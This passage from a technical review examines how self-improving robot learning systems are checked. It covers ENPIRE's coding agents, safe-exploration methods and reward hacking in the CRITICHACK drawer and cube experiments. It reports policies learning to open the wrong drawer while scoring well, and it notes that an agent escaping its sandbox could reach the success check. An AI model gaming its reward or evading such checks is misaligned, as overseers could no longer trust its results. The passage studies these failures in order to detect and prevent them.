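RECAP trains in separate rounds, which suits testing. In each round, the developer retrains both the policy and the value function from their original pre-trained versions, using all the data collected so far for that task, because Amin and colleagues found that this prevents drift over several rounds. A bad round can therefore affect later ones only through the data it added. A round takes about 200 hours of computing on one high-end graphics processor, on average, and the robots don't receive the new policy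 until training is finished, so the break between rounds is a natural time for an acceptance test.

### ENPIRE: an AI agent writes the check

Ghasemipour and colleagues also considered having a language model write the reward as code, but judged this impractical for real robots. They argued that dexterous tasks are hard to capture in a formula, that the code needs measurements a real robot may not have, and that revising the reward after every training run takes too long. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that this approach can work on a few narrow tasks. The system uses coding agents, AI systems that write, run and debug programs.

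In the first of two stages, an agent uses human feedback to write software that limits the robot's movement, checks whether it succeeded and resets the scene. The researchers then lock this software. In the second stage, the agent tries to raise the success rate without human help. It reads research papers, changes the training code, runs the policy on the robot, studies the videos and tries again. It may train a network by imitation or reinforcement learning, or write the robot's behaviour directly as a program.

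The researchers ran this on up to eight stations, each with two robot arms, one workstation and its own agent. The agents share code through Git, a tool for tracking changes to software, and copy one another's successful ideas. In the record of one pin-insertion run, the ideas are numbered up to at least 76. Of the highlighted ideas, the most useful was a term that keeps the policy close to demonstrated behaviour, which added 10.8 percentage points to the team's average success rate.

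The four tasks were pushing a T-shaped block into a target position, putting pins into holes 4 mm wide, seating a graphics card in its socket, and cutting a zip tie. Xiao and colleagues report 99% success on the block, pin and zip-tie tasks. With one robot, the agents needed about five hours for the block and more than an hour and a half for the pins. With eight robots, they needed about two hours for the block and 40 minutes for the pins, but used disproportionately more computing.

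The 99% is the share of rollouts in which the robot managed the task within a fixed allowance of eight retries, not its success rate on the first try. If the tries were independent, a policy that succeeded on 44% of them would reach 99% in eight. They aren't independent, because the robot can see what went wrong. Xiao and colleagues reasonably want to reward recovery, but a failed first try may bend a pin. For tasks with delicate contact, the reset routine also places the robot just before the hardest moment, for example with the pin already above the hole, so those results don't cover everything that could go wrong earlier.

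The agents' stopping rule, 50 successful episodes in a row, also has a statistical weakness. If one policy is chosen in advance, 50 clean trials give an upper bound of 5.8% on its failure rate, as calculated in the first section. An agent that tests many candidates and keeps one that passes has weaker evidence. If it tries 20 policies that each fail 5% of the time, the chance that at least one gets through 50 episodes cleanly is about 80%. A fresh set of trials of the chosen policy after the search would fix this.

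### Limits on the robot and guards on the check

ENPIRE's robots work unattended, so safety limits matter more than in the other two systems. Software confines each arm to a permitted range of positions and movements. If the arm crosses a limit, the attempt ends immediately, counts as a failure, and the reset routine starts. The gripper also has a cap on its motor's turning force, so it stalls in a bad contact instead of pushing until something breaks. Xiao and colleagues designed this to protect the gripper, the parts and the fixtures, so a station that shared its space with people would need additional safeguards.

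The F-15's limits and network ran on separate computers, but at an ENPIRE station one workstation runs the agent, the policy and the server that passes commands to the robot. A software sandbox confines the agent to its own code repository, where it can run commands without asking permission and has unrestricted internet access. If the agent gets out of the sandbox, it might reach the limits or the success check.

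The main danger for the check itself is a false positive, where it counts a failed attempt as a success. To guard against this, a person first records a few minutes of labelled successes and failures and sets targets for accuracy and speed. The agent then writes a program to perform the check and scores it on recordings that the agent can't use for training, with a scoring method it can't change. For the zip tie, the resulting program combines two camera views, since a strap lying behind the head of the tie can look threaded from one angle. The check for pins combines the camera image with the depth of the pin and the force on the arm, because a pin resting on the hole could look inserted in the image alone.

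In separate simulation tests, the researchers removed functions that would have revealed objects' true positions or let a script start over. This is sensible, since an agent told to maximise a score may use any available shortcut.

These guards are better than most, but the agent may study its mistakes on the held-out recordings before revising the program, so over many revisions it can fit the check to those particular examples. The recordings also predate the trained policies, so they may not include the ways a new policy fails. The same check supplies the reward and signals when the agent has reached its goal. An independent evaluator in Zhou and colleagues' sense would need a second way of judging, such as a person inspecting a random sample of the finished pins.

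### The three systems side by side

| | Steps-to-go | RECAP | ENPIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines success | The robot's model, by a threshold on its own prediction | A person, who labels every attempt | A program that an agent wrote, using recordings that a person labelled |
| What people still do | Reset the board and end stuck attempts | Label, correct and reset | Record examples, set accuracy targets and review the software before practice starts |
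| What changes between rounds | The policy | The policy and the value function | The policy, the training code and sometimes the whole method |
| What stays fixed | The grader | The pre-trained models from which each round starts | The success check, the reset routine and the limits |
| When updates happen | Every few minutes, in supervised practice | After each batch of attempts in the setting where the robot will work | Throughout unattended practice at a test station |

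A frozen grader makes scores from different rounds comparable, but it becomes less reliable as the policy's behaviour moves away from the grader's training data. RECAP updates its value function as the policy changes, so a rise in the estimates between rounds may come from a change in the value function rather than better performance. This matters less because the human labels provide a fixed reference.

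ENPIRE is the hardest of the three systems to test. The other two keep the same training method from round to round, so a developer can study how that method behaves on many tasks before trusting it. ENPIRE's agent may switch from imitation to reinforcement learning partway through an afternoon of training. Its earlier updates are then weak evidence about the next one, and developers need to test the agent as part of the learning process. Replacing the agent's language model with a newer one also changes the learning process, even if the policy on the robot stays the same.

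### How much learning happens on site

All three papers describe research systems, and only RECAP's robots collected experience in the settings where they were meant to be used. Even in RECAP, the robot runs a fixed policy while it collects data, and the developer retrains it afterwards.

The fleet systems from the first section update their policies faster, but under experimental conditions. In Wang and colleagues' trials, the robots learned together for four hours, gathered about 60 robot-hours of experience, and received a new policy after every 50 training steps. People stood ready to take over. This online training changed only the part of the network that generates movements, not the part that interprets images and language. On the long tasks, such as making tea, the average score rose from 0.79 before the online training to 0.91 after it. That score gives half credit for a step that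 the robot completes imperfectly or on a second try, so it isn't a success rate.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* describes a larger operation. In its run with 96 robots, some part of the system failed every 22 minutes on average, but only 1.3% of the total time was lost. The researchers tested each policy on two robots that had contributed no training data, which is a good precaution because a policy can adapt to the quirks of the machines it learned on.

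Commercial robots that learn at a customer's site have begun to appear. Evertiq's *Reimagine Robotics goes public with robots that ‘learn on the job’* (2026) describes robots that factory workers train by showing them what to do, watching them try and correcting them on the spot. This is a company's account of its own product, and the training signal comes from the worker rather than the robot. It still raises the question of who tests the robot after a correction, because the person changing its behaviour is no longer a specialist.

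None of these systems grades its own work at a customer's site and retrains without a person in the loop. But the parts exist, since Ghasemipour and colleagues removed the human labels and Xiao and colleagues automated the resets. Combining them in a warehouse appears to depend on engineering and willingness to accept the risk.

### The case for practising in simulation

Some researchers expect real robots to do little of this practice. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder bases this prediction on the history of language models. Developers first trained them to imitate text, which made them fluent but prone to confident errors. They then added reinforcement learning in environments that score the outcome, which Vedder says now uses most of the training compute. He thinks robots are still in the imitation phase and have the same reliability problems, and that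 people can't keep correcting them by hand for every new task. He is highly confident that developers will build conventional simulations from real scenes, run the reinforcement learning in them and transfer the result to the robot.

World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) makes a similar case on practical grounds. Tests on hardware are laborious and reveal failures slowly, whereas a simulation can turn one physical task into many controlled variations. The company bought a simulation developer in July 2026, so it has an interest in this conclusion. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* adds a technical result in favor of simulation. It describes PEAR, which trained a 27-billion-parameter reasoning model entirely in simulation to control robots, with task success as the only reward.

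Safety is another strong argument for simulation, because a simulated robot can drop ten thousand mugs without hurting anyone. The simulator also provides the exact position of every object and the force of every contact, so its grader can detect what cameras miss, as with the peg in the socket.

The difficulty is that simulated physics differs from real physics. Lee (2026) notes in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* that the company Figure trained a robot in simulation that then walked in reality without adjustment, but that this approach works less well for many other tasks. In ENPIRE, all three coding agents solved the block-pushing task in simulation, but two of them failed when they tried the same approach on a real robot, where friction and contact vary from one trial to the next. In the other direction, Ghasemipour and colleagues found that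 a policy trained on real recordings succeeded only about 22% of the time on a simulated copy of the same table. Practice in the simulation raised this to about 59%.

Vedder's analogy is weakest here because a maths problem in a training environment is the same problem that a user might ask, whereas a simulated shirt only approximates a real one. His forecast may still be right for rigid objects and walking, but tasks involving cloth, liquids or tight fits seem likely to need practice on real hardware for longer. If he is right in general, much of the danger of practice disappears, but the robot in the warehouse still receives updates. The developer would then have to test the simulator as part of the learning process, because a wrong friction value can train the policy to use a grip that fails on a real mug.

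## When a robot's reward model teaches it the wrong behaviour

A faulty grader can teach a policy the wrong behaviour, just as a faulty simulator can. The crude form of reward hacking is easy to notice because the scores rise while the robot stops doing the task. In a subtler form, the robot gets better at the task but also picks up a harmful habit that barely changes its score.

Developers usually make two checks before they trust a reward model. They check whether it scores recorded successes above recorded failures, and whether a policy trained on its scores succeeds more often. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed that a reward model can pass both checks while the robot increasingly handles the wrong object.

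### The drawer experiment

In the main task, a simulated robot arm is instructed to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends up at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt counts as a wrong-drawer failure if the robot has pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. In most of the other failures, the robot achieves little. Each attempt is classified using the simulator's record of the drawers' positions, which the reward model cannot access.

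The robot uses a diffusion policy, a network that refines random noise step by step into a short sequence of arm movements. It had first learned from demonstrations alone. In 512 test attempts, it succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14.1% of the time.

The main reward model was Robometer, which Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues introduced in *ROBOMETER* (2026). They trained it on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot to predict how far a task has progressed and to pick the better of two recordings. In the drawer experiment, Robometer received eight camera frames and the instruction, and the reward was the probability of success it estimated at the last frame. Each training run used 5,040 practice attempts. The researchers also tried RoboReward-8B, another general-purpose reward model, which grades attempts from 1 to 5.

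As a control, they trained the same starting policy on a true reward, which was how far the middle drawer actually opened. If practice alone made the robot pull at more drawers, the robot trained this way would do so too.

| Reward used in training | Runs | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
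| Robometer, with its published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 points | +11.1 points |
| True reward | 5 | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

Both outcomes rose in all five Robometer runs. Luo and colleagues then added three runs for each reward. Across all eight runs per reward, wrong-drawer failures were 8.3 points higher after training on Robometer than after training on the true reward (95% interval 5.0 to 11.6). The two groups shared the task, starting policy and training method, so the difference comes from the reward.

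The published recipe rewards the robot for predicted progress, penalizes it for each step, and ends the attempt once Robometer's estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a related set of drawer attempts, 89% of the wrong-drawer failures crossed that threshold, compared with 73% of the real successes.

The table understates the problem, because an attempt that opens both drawers counts as a success. The share of all attempts that pulled the upper drawer further out rose by 15.7 points under Robometer and by 5.0 under the true reward.

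The effect was smaller with a second starting policy and drawer layout, where Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-drawer failures by 3.8. This test was less clean because the policy had already trained on both reward models. The researchers compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training, across five runs. Most of the new wrong-drawer failures came from attempts that had previously achieved little. Of those attempts, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-drawer failures, and 50 wrong-drawer failures became successes.

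An acceptance test that counts only successes would approve all of these updates. A common definition of reward hacking would miss them too. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) applies the term to an update that raises the observed reward and lowers the intended one. Because the drawer training raised task success, it qualifies only if the intended reward also includes a large enough penalty for opening the wrong drawer. A developer therefore has to decide which failures are harmful, and count them separately, before training starts.

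### The same policies on a real arm

Luo and colleagues tested the first starting policy and six of its trained versions on a Franka Research 3, a common laboratory arm, with a real cabinet built to match the simulated one. None of the policies was trained on the real robot. Each trained policy had 40 trials, for a total of 120 per reward, and the starting policy also had 120.

On the real arm, the starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials. The policies trained with Robometer did so in 24.2% of trials, compared with 10.0% for those trained on the true reward, a difference of 14.2 points (95% interval 4.2 to 25.0). Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% after Robometer training, but with this number of trials, the rise could be due to chance. The evidence that Robometer training did harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helped.

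### Why both checks pass

A standard way to measure how well a grader separates successes from failures is to pick one of each at random and ask how often the success gets the higher score. A perfect grader achieves 1, and coin-tossing achieves 0.5. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer achieved 0.850, which looks good. But this number is a weighted average over the two kinds of failure:

*overall = λ × (successes against wrong-drawer failures) + (1 − λ) × (successes against other failures)*

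Here λ is the share of failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer (72 of 424, or 0.17). Robometer achieved 0.539 against these failures and 0.914 against the others, so its overall result was 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850. Because most of the failures were easy cases, this average hides that Robometer barely distinguishes the right drawer from the wrong one. When the researchers changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that had opened the middle one, which suggests that its scores reflect whether a drawer is opening but depend little on which drawer the instruction names.

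The second check passes because of how training changes the mix of attempts. Many training methods penalise the policy for moving far from its starting point. With such a penalty, the ideal result is a reweighted version of the starting policy:

*new frequency of an attempt ∝ old frequency × e^(score/β)*

When β is large, training is gentle, and an outcome becomes more common whenever its average score exceeds the average of the attempts it competes with. On the drawer task, every attempt competes with every other, so the comparison is with the average over all attempts, which was 0.32. Successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, both above that average. The other failures must therefore have averaged about 0.18.

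If every attempt earned the average score for its outcome and β were 0.5, the formula would raise successes from 17% to 30% of attempts and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%. Other failures would fall from 69% to 47%. The real training ended with about 27% successes and 25% wrong-drawer failures. Wrong-drawer failures can become more common without outscoring successes, as long as they outscore the feeble attempts that make up most of what an untrained policy does. Luo and colleagues treat the formula as an approximation because training the whole network can also create behaviour that the starting policy never showed.

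Under harder optimisation, the outcome that reaches the highest scores becomes dominant. This happened in separate experiments where training could only choose among 24 fixed noise patterns to feed a frozen policy. In one run, Robometer's average score rose from 0.30 to 0.79 while successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54. The second check would detect a collapse like this, but it doesn't detect the milder training that comes before.

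### Predicting the failure before training

The explanation uses only the starting policy's attempts, so the researchers could test it in advance. In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube lay nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so stacking the decoy competed directly with stacking the target. When the decoy was a similar red, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks that used the cube from the second position, whether it was the target or the decoy. The researchers therefore predicted trouble when the similar red decoy lay in the second position, but not in two other arrangements.

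All three predictions held. In the flagged arrangement, training on Robometer raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69%. In the other two, such stacks fell from 18% to zero and task success reached 88% and 84%. One of these harmless arrangements was identical to the harmful one except that the two cubes had swapped places. A developer who tested only the harmless layout would have concluded that the reward model was safe.

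A developer can use the same reasoning to check a reward model before training. The developer records one set of attempts by the starting policy, has a person or the simulator label the outcomes, and scores the attempts with the reward model. If the wrong-object attempts score higher on average than the attempts they compete with, training will probably make them more common. The check takes 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. Its prediction was correct in all nine studies where Luo and colleagues applied it, and in seven of them they made the prediction before training.

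This test takes few resources, and anyone who trains a robot on a learned reward should run it. It works only if someone has thought of the harmful failure and labelled it, and if the starting policy already commits that failure occasionally. The evidence comes from small policies built for two tabletop tasks, so a large vision-language-action model might behave differently.

### How often graders are wrong before any training

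Graders make many mistakes even when no policy has trained against them. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how well 13 detectors could judge whether a robot had succeeded, using 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of them with real robots. About three quarters of the failures happened naturally, while most earlier test sets contain failures that researchers staged or edited.

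The measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes and the share of failures that a detector recognises. Guessing scores 0.5. The best detector, Google's general-purpose Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. On contact-rich assembly, such as fitting a part into its socket, no detector exceeded 0.60 and the average was 0.52. Detectors did well when the outcome was clear from which object had moved, but badly when it depended on physical contact. A seated peg may differ from a nearly seated one by only a few dozen pixels. Newer models may do better than Gemini 3 Flash, which dates from 2025, but no model can detect contact that the camera didn't capture.

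All five models trained specifically to detect robot failures scored below the general models they were built from. RoboReward-8B, for example, scored 0.62, against 0.68 for its base model. Some published accuracies are also less impressive than they look. RoboFAC-7B, a specialised detector, had a reported accuracy of 80.6% on its own test set, but 79.7% of the attempts in that set were failures, so a detector that always answered "failure" would have done almost as well.

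Several detectors are biased towards reporting success. In the main comparison, one of the 14 sources was a set of 30 staged kitchen failures. Gemini 3 Flash labelled 18 of them as successes, and RoboReward-8B labelled all 30 as successes. Navasardyan and colleagues also read the reasoning of another model, Gemma-4-31B-it. The reasoning often included a doubt before the model answered "success". In one case an apple fell before it reached the bowl, but the reasoning described it as visible inside the bowl. They read only a small share of the errors and followed no fixed protocol, so this is weak evidence about how common the pattern is. Two of the specialised detectors had the opposite bias and answered "failure" to almost everything.

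Suppose a robot's grader has a balanced accuracy of 0.77 because it recognises 80% of successes (its sensitivity) and 74% of failures (its specificity). If the robot succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts, the grader will, on average, label 16 of the successes and 20.8 of the 80 failures as successes, so 57% of its 36.8 success labels will be wrong. If the robot succeeded half the time, only 25% would be wrong. Success labels are therefore least trustworthy early in training, when the policy is still poor.

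The effect of these labelling errors depends on the training method. A system that keeps the attempts labelled successful and trains the policy to copy them would mostly copy failures. Reinforcement learning can tolerate such errors better if they are random. A success earns an average reward of 0.80 and a failure 0.26, so training still favours success, though learning is slower.

### Why accuracy on recorded attempts overstates a grader

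But grading errors are often systematic. Suppose the same grader made all of its roughly 21 false-success errors on one kind of failure, in which the robot puts the mug into the neighbouring carton. Such an attempt would always earn 1, more than the 0.80 that a real success earns on average. The grader's accuracy on the 100 recordings would be the same as before, but practice would teach the robot to use the wrong carton. The effect of grading errors on training depends on whether the policy can learn to produce the attempts that cause them, which accuracy doesn't measure.

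Training also changes which attempts the grader has to judge. In the drawer experiment, wrong-drawer failures grew from 17% to about 34% of all failures. Even if Robometer had stayed as good at separating each pair of outcomes, its overall figure would have fallen from 0.85 to about 0.79 because these hard cases had become more common.

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, argues that a grader's errors matter more when its scores serve as a training reward. A grader that only sorts existing recordings can tolerate some errors, because nothing selected those recordings to exploit it. During training, the policy tries many variations and keeps the ones that score well, so it effectively searches for attempts that the grader overrates. A single region of wrong scores can be enough to spoil the training if the policy can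 reach it. Every published agreement rate that the survey collected came from attempts made without such a search, so those rates may not hold during training. Error margins that developers calibrated on earlier attempts are no longer guaranteed either.

The search may be slow when a person runs one training job and looks at the result, but it is faster in systems like the one built by Ghasemipour and colleagues, which update the policy every few minutes.

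### Scoring the gain with graders the policy never trained on

Wan and colleagues propose a test for this. The developer saves the policy at the start and the end of training, records attempts by both versions, and scores all of them twice: once with the grader that supplied the reward, and once with a panel of other graders that had no part in the training. Then

*share of the gain that transfers = panel's gain ÷ training grader's gain*

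For example, if the training grader's average score rises from 0.30 to 0.60 and the panel's rises from 0.30 to 0.45, the panel's gain is half the training grader's, a ratio of 0.5. A ratio near zero suggests that the policy has only learned to score well with its own grader, and a negative ratio means the panel rates the trained policy as worse. The developer should report both gains along with the ratio, since the ratio is erratic when the training grader's gain is very small. Wan and colleagues also recommend measuring the training grader's error on attempts from the first and last versions of the policy, using the same labelling method for both.

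Their literature search, which ended in July 2026, found no robotics study that measured a learned grader in this way. CriticHack, which appeared in October, comes close, but it uses the simulator's record of the drawers instead of a panel.

The test is worth running, but it would miss errors that the panel shares with the training grader. In the drawer experiment, RoboReward-8B gave successes and wrong-drawer failures the same average score, 0.95, so as a panel member it could not tell them apart. If each outcome kept its original average score, the policy trained with Robometer would gain about 0.09 on Robometer's scale and 0.05 on RoboReward's. If all the new wrong-drawer failures had been successes instead, the gains would have been about 0.10 and 0.05. RoboReward's gain is roughly half of Robometer's in both cases, so the comparison would not reveal that more than half of the apparent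 improvement in the first case consists of opening the wrong drawer.

The example also shows a problem with the ratio, which was only one half for a completely genuine improvement because the two models spread their scores differently. A developer needs to put the models' scores on a common scale, or compare the result with that of a policy trained on a true reward.

Reward models are likely to share errors because they are often built from the same family of models. Robometer and RoboReward, for example, both started from the Qwen3-VL vision-language models. In FailBench, two detectors' errors overlapped by only 28% on average, which suggests that a varied panel would catch many errors. But a majority vote of the three strongest detectors scored just 0.78, against 0.76 for the best single detector, and only 0.55 on contact-rich assembly. Adding detectors can't supply the missing information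 about contact if they all rely on the same camera image.

An average gain is also weak evidence about rare accidents, or about attempts that succeeded with too much force. A panel of judges, like a release test, loses its independence if the developer keeps choosing the policy that the panel scores highest. At least one judge should also have information that the training grader lacks, such as measurements of contact forces.

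### Better reward models, and what they leave unsolved

A better reward model helps. Liang and colleagues compared Robometer with a smaller version of RoboReward while a real robot arm learned to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on the table. Each reward model supplied the reward and detected when the robot had succeeded. During about 40 minutes of practice, RoboReward signalled success correctly 6 times and wrongly 45 times, often because the robot had picked up some other object. Robometer signalled success correctly 18 times and never wrongly. The policy's success rate rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward. On a harder task, putting toy corn in a pot and then adding the lid, the success rate rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward.

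These are large differences, although each success rate comes from only 20 trials. The absence of false successes among 18 declarations is only limited evidence of reliability, because by the formula for clean trials it is compatible with an error rate of up to 15%, even if the declarations were independent. The later drawer experiment found the kind of error that Robometer had avoided with the bowl. A grader's record on one task is therefore a poor guide to its performance on another, and each new combination of task, scene and starting policy needs its own check.

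Robometer's training included recordings paired with the wrong instruction, which should earn no reward, but those pairs came from different tasks across the whole collection. Luo and colleagues recommend adding harder examples, in which the robot performs the right action on the wrong object in the same scene. This seems likely to help with drawers, though they haven't tested it.

A simpler remedy is to give the grader a closer view. Navasardyan and colleagues used a model to pick out the region of the image that decides the outcome, cropped the recording to that region, and passed it to the detector. With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. Balanced accuracy rose by almost 11 points on one simulated source but fell by more than 4 points on each of two sources of real recordings. On contact-rich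 assembly, it rose only from 0.567 to 0.591. Cropping takes few resources and is worth trying, but nobody has tested whether it makes a reward harder to exploit. A tight crop could remove the evidence that the robot had moved something else.

Luo and colleagues had more success by changing what earns the reward. After each simulated attempt, they returned every object not named in the instruction to its original position, rendered the images again, and had Robometer score the new images. In these, an attempt that had opened only the upper drawer appeared to have achieved nothing. Training on this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as training on the true reward. It also eliminated wrong-cube stacks in the harmful arrangement, where task success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8%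 of trials, down from 24.2% with the ordinary Robometer reward.

This remedy has the best evidence of these, and it needs no human labels. But it requires a simulator that can reset individual objects, so it can't correct the reward of a robot that practises on real hardware. It also assumes that objects the instruction doesn't name should stay where they are, but sometimes a robot must move one object to reach another. A simpler rule, cancelling the reward whenever an unnamed object moves, failed on the drawer task because successful attempts also nudge the other drawers.

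Where simulation isn't available, a developer can train a small success classifier on labelled attempts at the specific task. Luo and colleagues trained one on 384 attempts, using labels from the simulator. Over six runs from the second starting policy, training on the classifier alone raised success by 15.8 points with no increase in wrong-drawer failures. A person could label 384 videos in a few days at most, so this looks worthwhile for a task that a robot will repeat thousands of times.

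### Checking an experience before learning from it

A learner can also judge whether new experience would change its behaviour for the worse. Opryshko and colleagues built such a method, Modification-Considering Value Learning, and tested it in simulation. It keeps a model of the reward and an estimate of long-term value, both of which start from data that contain no reward hacking. When a surprising reward arrives, the system makes two copies of the learner. One trains for a while with the new experience and the other trains for equally long without it. The system then runs both resulting policies and scores them with the same frozen estimate:

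*score = predicted rewards over the next n steps + estimated value of what follows*

It stores the experience only if the policy that trained with it scores at least as well as the other.

In one of the test worlds, the agent is meant to move a box upwards, but a faulty square pays a bonus of 5 each time the agent steps on it. An ordinary learner keeps returning to that square and pushes the box down. The new method forecasts this behaviour and scores it with the old estimate. The score is low because that estimate gives high scores for moving the box up, so the system discards the experience. A version that looked only one training step ahead didn't reliably prevent hacking, because the policy had hardly changed by then.

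Opryshko and colleagues tested the method in four small grid worlds and three simulated control tasks, with ten runs of each. It performed about as well as a learner trained on the true reward, while ordinary learners exploited the faults. They also proved a limit on the damage from one decision. If the estimate is never off by more than *ε*, the policy forecast to result from accepting an experience can be worse than the alternative by at most 2*ε*, since each of the two scores can be off by *ε*. Nothing in the method ensures *ε* is small, and small losses from many accepted experiences could add up.

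The comparisons made training 1.8 to 4.2 times slower on the control tasks. Most of the tests also used the simulator itself to run the forecast policies. A real robot would need an accurate learned simulator for this, or would have to try out a suspect policy physically. A simpler safeguard did nearly as well. A learner that froze its initial reward model and made no comparisons matched the true-reward learner in five of the seven tasks. In the other two, errors in the frozen model spoiled the result.

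The method protects a sound evaluator from later corruption, but it can't correct one that is wrong from the start. Before any practice, Robometer scored a wrong-drawer failure at 0.61 and a success at 0.64. If the gate relied on those scores, it would probably rate a policy that opened more wrong drawers as an improvement and store the experience.

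## A quadrotor that tries only settings it predicts to be safe

Even a perfect grader can penalize a robot for breaking a mug only after the mug is broken. Research on safe exploration tries to prevent this by limiting what a robot may try while it is learning. Early work restricted the settings of a simple controller. More recent work on neural policies checks each action before the robot carries it out, instead of restricting the settings.

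### Predicting how a setting will perform

In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) let a small four-rotor drone tune its own position controller. The controller multiplied the drone's distance from its target by one gain and its speed by another, and used the result to set how far the drone should tilt. Some pairs of gains would have crashed the drone, and no available model could identify them in advance.

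The researchers used a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts the performance of an untried setting from the trials so far. Each prediction has a mean and a standard deviation, which measures its uncertainty. Close to a setting that the drone has flown, the mean is near the measured score and the uncertainty is small. Further away, the mean returns to a prior guess and the uncertainty grows. A formula called the kernel determines how quickly this happens by giving the correlation *r* between the scores of any two settings.

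The researchers subtracted two standard deviations from the mean to get a pessimistic prediction. The safe set contains every setting whose pessimistic prediction is at or above a chosen threshold. Their algorithm, a version of SafeOpt, takes each new trial from that set. It picks the setting with the greatest uncertainty among those that might be the best or whose results might enlarge the safe set.

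Suppose only one gain changes, in steps of 0.015. Scores are on a scale where the threshold is 0, the uncertainty before any trial is 1, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The starting gain scores 1.5 on its first flight. For any other gain, the prediction is then

*mean = 1.5·r / 1.01*

*standard deviation = √(1 − r² / 1.01)*

where 1.01 is the prior variance plus the noise variance. With the kernel from the drone experiment, *r* is 0.904 for a gain one step away. The mean is 1.34, the standard deviation is 0.44, and the pessimistic prediction is 0.47, so the drone may try this gain. Suppose it scores 1.7. Repeating the calculation with both results moves the boundary:

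| Distance from the starting gain | Pessimistic prediction after one flight | After two flights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 0.47 | 1.49 |
| 0.030 | −0.32 | 0.75 |
| 0.045 | −0.89 | −0.08 |

The gain two steps away is now in the safe set, and the next one is just outside it. If the second flight had scored only 0.5, the set would not have grown in this direction.

### Thirty flights on a real drone

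The drone was a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, and an overhead camera system tracked its position. In each trial it had five seconds to move one metre sideways and settle there. The algorithm could choose from 10,000 pairs of gains, and the researchers deliberately included some that were certain to cause a crash. It started from a pair with which the drone flew stably but poorly. The threshold had to be somewhat below this pair's performance, or no neighbouring pair could have qualified as safe.

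In 30 trials the algorithm found gains that gave a fast, smooth response, and no trial fell below the threshold. The first trials stayed close to the starting gains, and later ones spread out as the safe set grew. An ordinary optimiser of the same family would have started with the pair of gains it was most uncertain about, and that pair makes the drone unstable.

This was an advance because the safety rule applied during practice as well as to the finished controller. But Berkenkamp and colleagues set the threshold on flying performance, relying on the fact that an unstable drone usually flies badly. Performance is a less reliable stand-in for safety in a warehouse robot, which can pack a mug perfectly and still bruise someone's hand.

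### What the guarantee assumes

*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), a longer paper by the same researchers, proves that every trial is safe with high probability under certain conditions. The algorithm must start from settings known to be safe, and the noise must stay within assumed limits. The performance function must also be smooth enough that its norm, a number that is larger for functions that vary more sharply, stays below a known bound.

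The theorem needs a multiplier calculated from that bound, but the drone experiment used a fixed value of 2. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) points out that a fixed multiplier voids the guarantee, and measures the effect on a simulated test function. Unsafe trials occurred in 2,862 of 10,000 runs when the multiplier was 2, and in none when it was calculated from the function's true norm. When the researchers deliberately set the norm too low, 1,338 runs included an unsafe trial.

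These figures don't estimate the risk to the drone, whose performance function was different. But a method that fails in 29% of runs would still complete a single run without a violation 71% of the time, so one clean run is weak evidence that a method is safe.

Nobody knows the true norm for a real machine. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) therefore concludes that, as long as safety depends on such a bound, nobody can currently ensure that algorithms of this type are safe in practice. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) responds by estimating the bound from the trial data and proving safety for the resulting algorithm. The 2024 paper instead replaces the norm with two quantities that an engineer can interpret. An untried setting is safe if

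*measured score − largest possible noise − L × distance ≥ threshold*

where *L* is the steepest slope that the performance function can have. This rule holds with certainty if both limits are correct. The engineer still has to know *L* before the first trial, because estimating it from experiments would require trials that must themselves be safe.

The number of settings limits SafeOpt more severely, because the method evaluates its predictions on a grid. With 100 values per gain, two gains give 10,000 combinations and four give 100 million, so SafeOpt can't tune the weights of a vision-language-action model.

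### When the drone changes after its trials

The proof also assumes that performance depends only on the settings. A worn motor or a replaced part violates this assumption, and Nguyen and colleagues list wear, sensor drift and maintenance among the changes robots undergo after deployment. In the original SafeOpt, the safe set can only grow. The drone version recalculates the set after every trial but gives old results the same weight as new ones.

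In *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe, 2023), a small Crazyflie drone tuned four gains of its position controller. The researchers then multiplied the gains of the separate controller that keeps the drone level by 0.65. This has the same effect as giving that controller a wrong value for the drone's inertia. With a version of SafeOpt that kept exploring, the drone crashed in all 50 simulated runs.

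With a multiplier of 0.40, the real drone crashed in two of ten runs. A version that had stopped exploring and kept its best setting also crashed in two of ten, so ending the learning did not protect the drone from a changed component.

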